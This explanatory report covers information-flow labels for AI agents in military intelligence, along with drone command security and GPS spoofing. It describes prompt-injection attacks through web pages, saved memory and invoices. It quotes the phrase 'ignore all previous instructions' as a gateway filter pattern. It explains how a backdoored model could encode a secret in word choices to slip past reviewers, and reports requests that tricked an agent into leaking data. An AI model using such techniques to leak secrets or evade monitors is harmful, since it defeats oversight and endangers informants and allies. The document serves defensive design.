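| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. It did worse at travel, where many tools could safely run on untrusted data and the variables mostly led GPT-4o to make mistakes. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent doubled to 16 points. Current models would probably handle variables better still.

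Even a better model can't complete every task under the policy, because some tasks conflict with it. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants it to do. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on what the agent finds in the data, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

The tests created variables for untrustworthy data but left out two features that the analyst's unit would need, variables for confidential data and fixed-format answers. AgentDojo is also dated. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) declined to use it in *APPA* because leading models now resist its standard attacks without any added defence. Resisting those attacks doesn't show that a model would resist an intelligence service that spent months preparing a web page for it.

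### Asking people less often

Many agents already ask a person before doing anything important, so a fair test of label tracking should count how often it makes asking unnecessary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures: the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. The paper argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because they allowed the protected agent no approvals but let the unprotected agent act as if a person had approved everything.

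The Prudentia agent builds on FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its model the policy, so the model may open a variable it doesn't need and cause its own later calls to be blocked. Prudentia gives the model the labels and the rules. Before opening a variable, the model has to give a reason why this is necessary and list the calls it plans to make next. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

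Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. The analyst would instead read the news page and declare it safe, which would make her responsible for every sentence, including any she skimmed. Ten separate approvals would at least show her ten specific actions, and that could be worth the extra clicks for a page that an enemy may have written.

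Kolluri and colleagues decided not to offer the same shortcut for lowering a confidentiality label. Whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so Prudentia prompts for a decision on each release.

### Labels that outlast a conversation

An attack can persist in the notes an agent saves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature in which a web page or document planted instructions among the user's saved preferences. From then on, the application sent all the user's conversations to the attacker's server. Girrens and Wang give an example that needs no planted instructions. On Monday, a user asks an agent to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice, and the payment would go to the attacker.

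In SPA, every saved result keeps its label. When a new request arrives, the planning model receives only its own descriptions of the saved results, written before those results existed. It writes a complete plan, which ordinary software checks before any step runs. On Tuesday, the software would detect that the account number came from a Low source and reject the payment. The analyst's agent could use this method to keep notes from Secret/NORTH work without them later appearing, unlabelled, in an Unclassified conversation.

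SPA also prevents leaks through conditions, which explicit secrecy misses. If a step runs only when some condition holds, the step takes on the label of the data in the condition. A plan to send SUMMARY only if the informant's report mentions a departure would fail, because the sending step would count as Secret/NORTH.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. Without label checks, only 4 of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with them none did. The checks also cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly by rejecting plans that used outside data in important actions. When they split the same tasks into series of two to five requests, the checks cut the share from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from planning before reading. The tests are weaker evidence about poisoned notes, since Girrens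 and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack is a weak test of delayed harm.

SPA also has an optional mode for tools whose descriptions an attacker has written, a threat that FIDES assumes is absent. In this mode, SPA uses only the request to plan with imaginary tools, then matches them to real ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs. A classified network can deal with this threat more easily by having people review and sign each tool description.

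In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) also check plans before they run, but they use the type system of an existing programming language, Haskell. Types normally prevent mistakes such as adding a number to a word. Here they also encode the security policy. In the drone's case, a programmer could define a type for assessed ship positions that only the radar database can produce, and a function for drafting tasks that accepts only positions of that type. If the agent wrote a program that passed this function a position copied from the news page, the program would fail the check and never run.

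An agent's program can also call another agent once it has some results, under the same or tighter restrictions, so it can adapt as it runs. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

### Recovering after a block

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a conversation's label is too restrictive for a message, reading more data cannot make the label less restrictive, because reading can only add restrictions. Their system, APPA, therefore responds to a blocked call with a list of approved ways to proceed. An authority, such as the watch officer, can approve that exact call, which leaves the label unchanged and does not authorize the next call. A trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. If the rules require an earlier step, the agent can complete it.

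APPA can also prevent the problem by having a temporary copy of the agent read a document. The copy starts with the conversation's current label, because a less restrictive one would let it pass on secrets the agent had already read as if they weren't secret. It may return only values in a form that the main agent fixed beforehand, such as a yes or no, or a whole number within set limits. The system then discards the copy's conversation. For the news page, the copy might return the number of ships mentioned, from 0 to 20. The system checks only the form of the answer, so a page written by an enemy can still make the copy return 0 when the true number is 3. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether the main agent may trust the number.

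APPA also improves the handling of tools that read and send data in one step. If a tool fetches the informant's report and emails it, checking the conversation's label before the call won't catch the leak, because the report hasn't been fetched yet. APPA relies on the tool's declaration of what it returns to work out what the label would be after the fetch, and blocks the call before it starts. When a call is allowed, APPA checks the actual result again before the model sees it.

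On 20 corporate workflows, agents using APPA with three models completed 87% to 91% of the tasks, and none of 600 test runs ended in a successful attack. With one of the models, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without the temporary copies, and to 35% without the suggested ways forward. Two configurations based on FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. These results are stronger evidence for APPA's recovery methods than against FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues set up the FIDES configurations themselves and warn that the policies left out several rules the workflows tested, such as exact recipients and a required order of steps.

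### A gateway built on Bell-LaPadula

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) takes a more traditional approach. It adapts OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to chat services and other tools, for organisations that handle regulated or classified data. The adapted version is a gateway through which requests between the user, the model and the tools pass. Its strict version refuses add-on modules without an approved signature, blocks connections to computers that are not on an approved list, and keeps a log in which later changes can be detected.

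The access rules come directly from Bell-LaPadula. Metere chose the model because disclosure is the main risk in the settings he had in mind, a computer can compare its labels quickly and predictably, and hospitals and banks also grade their information. An organisation can define its own levels or use a ready-made set.

The US government set has six ranks, including one for controlled unclassified information and one for "Top Secret//SCI", although SCI is a system of compartments, not a higher level. Labels can also list the countries that may receive the data, but Metere's definition of dominance compares only ranks and compartments. Anyone using enclawed with a coalition partner should check that something else enforces these releasability markings.

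Metere left Biba's integrity rules for future work. If the analyst's agent ran at Secret/NORTH behind enclawed, it could read the saved news page and then change the drone's Secret/NORTH task list, just as in the original Bell-LaPadula model. The gateway removes invisible characters from incoming text, marks lines that imitate the start of a system message, and can flag phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". But a planted sentence saying that boats have been gathering in the eastern inlet would pass through unchanged and unflagged. Metere doesn't claim a complete defence against prompt injection. The gateway can make an agent wait for a person's approval before certain types of action, and a careful administrator would include changes to the task list.

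All 356 of Metere's own tests pass, including 95 that simulate attacks on parts such as the signatures and the log. Together they run in about a second, which suggests that they test the gateway's code rather than the behaviour of a working agent. An organisation would still have to connect each user's clearance to a login, enforce the same labels in the operating system and find an approved way to move data between networks.

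### Which inputs shaped the output

All these systems cautiously assume that any document a model has read may have shaped any sentence it then writes, because nobody can yet tell which ones did. Each sentence must therefore carry the labels of all those documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Variables and temporary copies postpone this by keeping documents away from the main model, but they don't help when the task is to compare the documents.

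Researchers have proposed several ways to track labels more finely. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of inputs that would produce a similar answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from those inputs alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without the other inputs. The choice of inputs could still leak some information, because the method examines all of them before choosing.

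Another idea is to replace fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. These estimates may not reflect how dangerous the information would be to disclose. In a page-long summary of ship movements, an informant's report might contribute only the departure time, which is 11 bits, but disclosing it could get him killed.

A third approach is to remove or alter an input and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. This gives direct evidence about one document at a time, but it can fail when sources overlap. If two secret reports both give the minute of departure, removing either one leaves the summary unchanged, so the test wrongly suggests that neither contributed. To rule out this error, the software would have to try removing every combination of documents, and twenty documents have more than a million combinations.

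The most ambitious proposal is to trace the information through the model's internal computations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as a research direction, not a working method. Tracing would require a description of the model accurate enough for software to apply the label rules to it.

A quicker option is to have a language model judge which sources mattered, as some researchers' systems do. But the label would then be a guess, and the check before each tool call would depend on it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving a model this role at all. Even if a reference monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for inputs it gets wrong.

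## Releasing information to a lower level

Many of the people who act on military secrets have lower clearances than the people who collect them. An order based on Top Secret intercepts may go to a pilot cleared only for Secret, and a warning based on the informant's report may go to a partner navy. In *Revision of DoD ADP Security Directives*, Mahoney (1978) described how an intelligence officer with the necessary clearance picked out part of the data and handed it to the operations staff. Mahoney expected this to become too slow once commanders needed the data immediately.

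Bell-LaPadula allows such releases only by exempting a trusted subject from the *-property, and it does not limit what that subject then writes to a lower label. One trusted program might remove the informant's details, while another copies the whole report to the partner's network. Both leave the system in what the model defines as a secure state, so proving that the system obeys the model does not show whether the trusted program releases only what it should.

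According to Mahoney, verifying a trusted program was so hard that nearly all programs stayed untrusted. In later multilevel systems, some components accumulated so many labels that no user could open their output. Designers solved this by trusting those components, but the trusted part grew to include databases and window software and became too large to check.

### Diodes, the Pump and guards

Moving information upward is easier. A data diode carries data in one direction only. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no hardware for sending anything back. The analyst's command could use a diode to copy public web pages to its Secret network, and no software fault on the Secret side could send a reply through it. The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived.

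Reliable transfer from a lower level to a higher one needs acknowledgements, which travel downward and can become a covert channel. A Trojan horse on the Secret side could acknowledge quickly to send a 1 and slowly to send a 0. The US Naval Research Laboratory built the Pump to limit this. It stores incoming messages in a buffer, delivers them to the Secret side, and sends its own acknowledgements to the lower side at partly random times. A slow receiver can still fill the buffer and delay the sender, so the Pump reduces the channel's capacity but does not eliminate it.

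Neither device can deliver a summary to the partner, so armed forces use guards, which inspect each message between two networks and pass, change or reject it. A guard works best on messages with fixed fields. It can check that a position report contains a latitude, longitude and time, then round all three and delete everything else. Guards are much worse at prose. For example, a list of forbidden words would catch "informant" but not the exact time the patrol boat left harbour.

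A person therefore usually reviews free text. Files can also contain data that a reviewer can't see, such as a pattern that malicious software has hidden in a satellite photograph. One remedy is to turn documents into plain images and compress photographs until any hidden pattern is lost.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Amazon design for running AI agents, cites a finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests they get from Claude Code. Someone who almost always clicks "yes" has little reason to keep reading closely, although the finding doesn't show that any of the approvals were wrong.

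### Why the networks stay separate

The US Defense Department spent several billion dollars between about 1980 and 2005 on research into systems that could hold data at several classification levels at once. Most government systems still run at system high. The US military has separate networks for unclassified, Secret (SIPRNet) and Top Secret (JWICS) data, with guards and one-way devices between them.

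The main reason is cost, since each network can use ordinary commercial computers and software, while multilevel systems need special software and specially trained administrators. Separation used to be expensive too. Mahoney reported that securing each remote site at one Air Force computer centre cost about $50,000, and that switching a shared machine between levels took 20 to 45 minutes. Now an office can give an analyst two computers and a switch that connects her keyboard and screen to either one.

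The alternative can be hard, as Britain's Royal Air Force found when it spent ten years and £500 million on a system to manage stores ranging from boot polish to nuclear bombs. The first version had two databases connected by a pump. After the Cold War, classification rules relaxed and the RAF found that almost all the remaining Secret information never changed, so it put that information on a CD and locked it in a safe.

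An AI agent that needs sources from all three US networks has to run on the Top Secret one, with the lower sources copied upward. Under Mahoney's definition of system high, everything it writes then counts as Top Secret until a person has reviewed it. If the agent writes 500 summaries a day for the partner, someone has to review them all before release. The command also needs a separate copy of the language model on each network. Updates can go up through a diode, but records of the model's mistakes can't go down to the supplier without a review.

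An agent on a lower network may also rely on false information. In a standard example of US practice, a ship secretly carries missiles to Iran while its Unclassified record shows engine spares for Cyprus. A planning agent that sees only the cover story might add more cargo for Cyprus. British systems instead reply that the cargo is classified, which prevents the mistake but reveals that there is something to hide.

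Some networks let users view websites on a lower network and click on links, but not type anything. This restriction helps prevent careless mistakes by honest users, but it is much weaker against a compromised agent, which could send a secret through its choice of links and keep clicking all day.

### Can a language model write the Unclassified version?

Suppose the command lets a language model turn the informant's Secret/NORTH report into an Unclassified summary and send it without review. The language model is then a trusted subject, and it could release too much in three ways.

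The most likely failure is an ordinary mistake. If the model has no record that only one person was on the quay, it may remove the informant's name but keep the exact minute of departure, which would identify the informant. Even if only one summary in a thousand contained such a detail, a system writing 500 a day would leak one every two days on average. People make these mistakes too, and a good model might make fewer than a tired clerk. But an attacker with a stolen copy of the model could test attacks on it thousands of times, which isn't possible with a clerk.

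The source may also contain planted instructions, because intelligence reports quote web pages, intercepted messages and people who may be working for the other side. An adversary could use one of those quotations to tell the model that partners always need exact times.

The third danger is a message hidden in harmless prose. Suppose a summary has 11 places where either of two words would fit, such as "left" or "departed". A model with a backdoor could use the first word for a 0 and the second for a 1. The boat left at 07:42, which is minute 462 of the day, or 00111001110 in binary, so the 11 word choices are enough to send the time. A human reviewer would see only an ordinary paragraph about shipping. A second model that has never seen the report could reword the summary, which would disrupt this code but might preserve one based on the order of the facts.

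Until someone solves all three problems, a language model shouldn't have the exemption. It can still write the draft, which is most of the work. It can also look for mistakes in other drafts, as long as its approval isn't enough to release them. *Agent libOS* (2026) follows this rule for software agents by letting a language classifier block an action or refer it for a further decision, but not authorise it.

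### Counting the bits in an answer

The amount a program can leak is much easier to limit if it may answer only by choosing from a fixed list. A choice among N options reveals at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight reveals at most 3. A series of k answers has Nᵏ possible versions and reveals at most

k × log₂ N bits.

A hundred answers, each chosen from eight options, can therefore reveal up to 300 bits, which is enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The table shows how many answers are needed to reveal different secrets in full.

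| Secret | Size | Answers needed, with eight options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an informant on the quay | 1 bit | 1 |
| The minute the patrol boat left | 11 bits | 4 |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 86 |
| A 100-megabyte satellite image | 800 million bits | About 267 million |

A limit of 40 answers would protect the key, because the answers could reveal at most 120 bits, leaving an attacker with about 2¹³⁶ possible keys, far too many to try. The same limit would not protect the minute of departure, and no useful limit can protect a one-bit secret. The count must also include everything the recipient can distinguish. If the program sometimes refuses to answer, it has nine options, and a hundred answers can reveal 317 bits. Varying the time of each answer would reveal more.

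Eisenach and colleagues use this arithmetic in a design they have not yet built into L3M. One agent can read secrets but has no network connection, and another has a connection but no access to secrets. The second agent writes a menu of options, and the first replies with the number of its choice. For the analyst, the second agent might write eight summaries of the news page, each giving a different likelihood that the boat has sailed. The first agent would read the informant's report and choose one. Each choice would release at most 3 bits, however many reports the agent read.

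The design works only if the person or program writing the menu has not seen the secrets. If the first agent wrote the options, their wording could carry any amount of secret information, and the system would have to count every character. When the condition is met, the exempted program only has to check that the reply is a whole number from 1 to 8 and that the daily limit has not run out, so it can be simple enough for a person to verify line by line. The program can't judge whether a particular choice is harmless.

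The design also limits what an agent can leak to the amount of secret data it has read, because processing a secret can't create more information about it. If an agent reads 64 bytes of secret data and then sends two 50-byte messages, it has leaked at most 64 bytes, not 100.

For free text, these limits are too loose to help much. A 600-character summary takes up 4,800 bits, and even compressed to a quarter of that size, it could hold the minute of departure a hundred times over. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) still recommends keeping a running total for outgoing messages, because it also covers codes that nobody has thought of, which a search for known secrets would miss.

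*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with measurements from a system in which a small local model reads private documents and uses a larger cloud model to help answer questions about them. A ledger tracks how much each answer might reveal. In 48 tests on each of two types of question, a code planted in the documents never reached the cloud except in the answer. A limit of about 23 bits per answer kept much of the improvement in accuracy, but it is too loose to protect a short secret such as a departure time, which would use less than half the limit even if given to the minute.

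Like the fixed-format answers in FIDES, a number from 1 to 8 cannot contain planted instructions. But a recipient can still extract detailed information through a series of well-chosen questions. If the partner may ask whether the boat left before noon, then before six, and so on, 11 yes-or-no answers will give the exact minute it left.

### Release as a separate, checked step

Several systems from 2026 take the decision to release information away from the agent that is doing the work. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, first showed why written instructions are not enough. They tested an agent whose instructions set out a strict procedure for obtaining consent before sharing private data, and got around it with three ordinary-looking requests:

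- They asked the agent to fill in its section of a shared page, which it treated as routine work. It leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items.
- They gave it a mixture of true and false records and asked it to delete the false ones. The agent wrote nothing secret, but the records it left were the true ones. It leaked 75.6%.
- They asked by email for the single word "completed", while a shared page asked for the details. It leaked 43.8%.

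Their defence, FlowSeal, is ordinary software that intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. If protected data might reach someone who is not permitted to see it, the software calls a separate language model, which sees only the protected records and the proposed text and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. Leakage from the three attacks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the written procedure.

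Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal satisfies a property like the ban on writing down, unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. That model is therefore a trusted subject. Leakage in the first attack rose to 24.9% when the researchers replaced it with a rule that allowed everything, and the agent completed no tasks when they blocked everything. They acknowledge that the checker can miss paraphrased secrets and that an attacker might split a fact across several messages. They also left prompt injection out of their tests, although a planted sentence in a protected record would reach the checker along with the rest of the record.

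FlowSeal also withheld information that it should have shared. In tests where the data's owner was willing to consent, only 32.7% of the sensitive items reached the person entitled to them, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. The agent often failed to ask for consent. On a battlefield, this kind of failure could keep a warning from reaching an ally.

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also controls what happens to information after its release. The application's designers provide several disclosures, from a full explanation to a bare result, and the system chooses the least revealing one sufficient for the task. It attaches rules about who may receive the information, for what purpose and for how long, and whether they may forward or store it. In one test, the researchers released identical text with and without enforcement of these rules. Enforcement reduced the share of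 forbidden later uses that succeeded from 99.9% to 0.4%, while 99.6% of permitted deliveries still arrived.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much the agents' internal messages helped an attacker guess a private fact. The messages raised the attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points when agents shared everything and by 3.5 points under MNC. Restricting the agents to short, fixed receipts also gave 3.5 points, so most of the reduction came from the form of the messages.

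MNC can also set a budget for the total estimated risk of a series of disclosures. The strictest budget tested held the attacker's gain to 1.2 points, but the agents completed only 42.1% of their tasks. With a budget ten times larger, the figures were 4.8 points and 56.7%. These budgets rely on estimates of risk, so they don't provide the firm guarantee that counting bits does. The rules about forwarding and storage work only where MNC's software is running, and a partner navy may not agree to install it.

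For the analyst, a release step that combines the safest parts of these designs might work like this:

1. The agent fills in a form with a type of vessel from a fixed list, a grid square and one of four six-hour periods. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this sort of narrow release and treats a model's free-text explanation only as data.
2. A small trusted program checks the form and adds its size in bits to a running total for the partner.
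3. A language model compares the form with the informant's report. It may block the release or send it to a specialist, but it can't approve it.
4. An officer with the authority to release the information approves the exact message for one recipient. As in Agent libOS, the approval works once and lapses if anything in the message changes.
5. The guard checks the approval and sends the message.

Giving the boat's departure as a six-hour period would leave 360 possible minutes instead of one. The officer still has to judge whether that is vague enough to protect the informant, which depends on who else could have seen the boat.

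### The Pentagon's classification pilot

These release steps leave the original report Secret. The Pentagon is also testing AI for choosing a document's label. According to ExecutiveGov, Feinberg's memo of 5 October 2026 gave the Secretary of the Air Force 180 days to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME, and put the under secretary for intelligence and security in charge of oversight. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the roll-out on 24 November.

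In original classification under the US system, a designated official decides whether information needs protection and at what level. In derivative classification, other staff apply that decision to new documents, usually by following a written guide. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, noted that human officials have historically made the original decisions. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for those decisions, which could mean that it will record and apply them or that it will make them itself. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use.

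According to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, an Air Force tool called Battering Ram turns paper guides into a database that could list the conditions under which information is Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, said that under some existing guides the same document could be either Unclassified or Top Secret. Software that finds such contradictions carries little risk, and it is useful even if people make every decision. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* shows that the Air Force also wants faster labelling so that it can share data more quickly during joint operations.

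Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) described a Pentagon request for this kind of tool, which would help choose labels and automatically remove passages a reader was not allowed to see. More recent research has been cautious. *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a technical report sponsored by the Air Force, calls for larger and better-prepared sets of training documents. Slides released by the US Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB, 2024) state that some decisions to keep information classified will always need human review.

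Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that a label set too low can expose a plan or capability to an enemy, while one set too high can keep information from allies who need it. He thought most information was probably not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. He also worried that AI could make mistakes faster, and that an enemy could combine many declassified pieces into something secret.

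A simple calculation shows how certain a system should be before it lowers a label. Let p be the probability that a page really is Secret, L the harm from releasing a Secret page, and H the harm from withholding a harmless one. Releasing the page has the lower expected harm only if

p × L < (1 − p) × H, or p < H / (H + L).

If releasing a Secret page is 999 times as harmful as withholding a harmless one, the system should release a page only when the chance that it is Secret is below one in a thousand. Even if ACME wrongly released only one page in 10,000 from the department's paper backlog of 140 million pages, it would expose 14,000 Secret pages.

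The right threshold also depends on the document. Keeping a 30-year-old supply report secret for another year probably does little harm, and the department can't take back a secret once it is published. But if a warning about mines stays Secret for another hour, an ally's ship may sail into them. A cautious arrangement would let ACME raise labels by itself but require an official's approval to lower them, though this would add to the overclassification that the pilot is supposed to reduce.

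## Keeping autonomous vehicles under authorised command

After an officer approves a task for the analyst's drone, the order travels by radio, which an enemy can receive, jam or imitate. The drone then steers by satellite signals and camera images, which the enemy can also influence. Label checks at headquarters cover none of this, so the drone needs its own protection for everything it receives and sends.

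### Five flows through the analyst's drone

The table gives each flow a confidentiality and an integrity label, with the integrity levels used earlier for the agent.

| Flow | Label | Rule | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in | (Secret/NORTH, High) | No read up for listeners, no write up for forgers | Encryption and authentication |
| Navigation signals in | (Unclassified, Low) for civilian GPS, (Unclassified, Medium) for the military signal | No read down by High flight software | Encrypted military signals, comparison with other instruments |
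| Sensor data in | (Secret/NORTH, Low) | No read down by High flight software | A separation kernel, which controls which programs receive the data |
| Video out | (Secret/NORTH, Low) | No write down to outsiders' receivers | Encryption, plus authentication to expose forged video |
| Software and model updates in | (Secret/NORTH, High) | No write up | Signed updates |

The camera images are Secret because they show where the command is looking, and they have Low integrity because anyone can put something in front of the camera. The military GPS signal has Medium integrity because it is hard to forge, although an enemy might record and rebroadcast it.

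To authenticate a command m, the control station computes a short tag,

t = MAC(k, n, m),

where MAC is a message authentication code, k is a secret key shared with the drone, and n is a counter that rises with every message. The drone computes the tag for itself. It obeys only if the two tags match and n is higher than any value it has already accepted. An enemy without the key has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing a 128-bit tag. The counter stops him from recording a genuine order to return to base and replaying it the next day.

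Sending video by radio is a write to an Unclassified object, since anyone in range can receive the signal. The encryption program reads Secret/NORTH images and writes to that object, so under Bell-LaPadula it must be a trusted subject. The exemption is reasonable because the program does one small job that people can check, unlike a language model that summarises reports.

A correct tag proves only that someone with the key sent the command. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, a virus that infected the ground cockpits of American Predator and Reaper drones in 2011 recorded the pilots' keystrokes. A virus that could also enter keystrokes might have sent commands with valid tags. The two-person approval of drone tasks would help only if the approving officer used a separate machine.

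Signed updates have the same limitation. The drone can check who approved the software but not whether they were right to approve it, so it will install a model with a backdoor if the supplier has signed it. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In Biba's terms, the code starts at Low and the reviewer endorses it. The instruction also requires a record of the models and versions used, which would help engineers find every affected drone if one of those models was compromised. The drone should also reject any update older than the version it is running, or an enemy could reinstall a signed version with a known flaw.

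### The Predator video

*Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reports the best-documented failure, in which militants in Iraq regularly captured live video from American Predator drones with software that cost as little as $25.95. US officials confirmed this. The drones sent the video unencrypted, so the militants needed only to receive it.

*Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) reported that there was no evidence that militants could control the drones or interfere with their flights. American forces had, however, found drone footage on a captured militant's laptop earlier that year. The militants could watch the drones' video and might have used it to hide or move.

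Officers had discussed the missing encryption in 2004 and 2005, but they worried mostly about integrity. They feared that Russia or China might intercept the video, alter it and feed it to American commanders. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern, and officials assumed that insurgents couldn't exploit the flaw. Nobody has shown that anyone altered the video.

Encryption would have stopped the militants, but it would not have fully addressed the officers' fear, because some ciphers let an enemy change parts of a message without being able to read it. Authentication prevents that. Both require keys, and every patrol that needs to watch the video must have the right one. A patrol with an expired key loses the video, just as it would if the enemy jammed the signal.

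### False navigation signals

A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even very small timing errors affect the calculated position. Civilian GPS signals have a public format and carry no authentication, so anyone with suitable equipment can transmit convincing false ones, which is called spoofing.

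In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. He said they then sent false GPS signals, so that the drone landed in Iran while its navigation system put its position at its base in Afghanistan. The two places had almost the same altitude, and he blamed the difference of a few metres for the damage to the drone's underside.

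If his account is right, the drone followed its genuine rule for returning home but used a false position, and nobody broke the encryption on the command link. Authenticating commands would therefore not have helped.

American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Experts consulted by the Christian Science Monitor doubted that Iran could detect a stealth aircraft, jam its encrypted GPS signal at high altitude and substitute a signal that the drone would accept. Most thought it more likely that the drone had failed and glided to a rough landing. But Robert Densmore, a former US Navy specialist in electronic warfare, told the newspaper that even modern military GPS was very susceptible to manipulation. The damaged underside fits both explanations, so how Iran obtained the drone remains disputed.

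Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin showed in June 2012 that part of the method works. At White Sands in New Mexico, they sent false civilian GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. These made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot brought it down, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. A year later the team steered a yacht off course in the Mediterranean. Both targets used civilian signals and their owners had agreed to the tests, so the results don't show that Iran could have forged the encrypted military signal.

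Since July 2025, civilian receivers have had a way to authenticate the navigation data broadcast by Europe's Galileo satellites. An enemy can still record the genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which changes the position a receiver calculates without changing the data.

The drone can also compare GPS with its inertial sensors, which track its movements without using radio. A careful attacker begins by sending signals that match the drone's true position, then shifts them gradually. At one metre per second, the false position would be 3.6 kilometres out after an hour. If the inertial estimate can be wrong by up to one kilometre after an hour, the comparison would expose this attack but miss one that moved the drone by half a kilometre in that time.

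Comparing the GPS position with the inertial estimate is less useful in the many navigation systems that continually correct the inertial estimate with GPS. A slow attack on the GPS signal then shifts both positions together, so they continue to agree. Biba's low-water-mark policy correctly classifies the inertial estimate as Low once it has been corrected with Low signals. A designer who wants an independent check has to keep a second estimate that never uses GPS.

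### Keeping an intruder away from the flight controls

A drone's computer runs software of very uneven quality. The flight control software is fairly small and engineers test it heavily, while the camera software may need a full operating system and an image model. On an ordinary computer, an attacker who takes over the camera software may also be able to reach the flight controls.

A separation kernel prevents this by dividing the computer into partitions and letting data pass between them only through channels the designer has listed. Rushby proposed the idea in 1981. The kernel treats the partitions like separate machines connected by a few wires, so an analyst can check these connections without trusting the software in every partition.

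DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt software on its mission computer around a kernel called seL4. DARPA then gave a team of professional attackers full control of the partition that handled the camera. The attackers could crash that partition, but they could not get out of it or disrupt the flight controls. In a final demonstration in 2017, the helicopter also withstood attacks in flight.

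The evidence for seL4 includes formal proofs as well as one team's failure to break it. The kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, and in 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. They later proved that a partition can't alter data it has no permission to write, and that the kernel enforces a form of noninterference between partitions. This is close to what Schell and his colleagues wanted from a security kernel in 1973. The proofs assume the hardware works correctly, and the noninterference proof doesn't cover timing channels.

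The kernel also can't verify the content of messages that cross a permitted channel. If the camera partition is allowed to send a boat's position to the flight software, an attacker who controls that partition can send a false position. The flight software must therefore check that following the boat would keep the drone inside its approved zone and within its speed limits.

Proofs of this kind take specialists a long time, and changing the verified code can mean repeating part of the work. DARPA's later PROVERS programme is developing tools to let ordinary software teams do this work. Meanwhile, the armed forces want autonomous systems quickly. Defense Secretary Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A day later,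 the Army issued its own guidance, which aims to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance systems and "autonomous fires" (weapons such as artillery) by fiscal year 2028.

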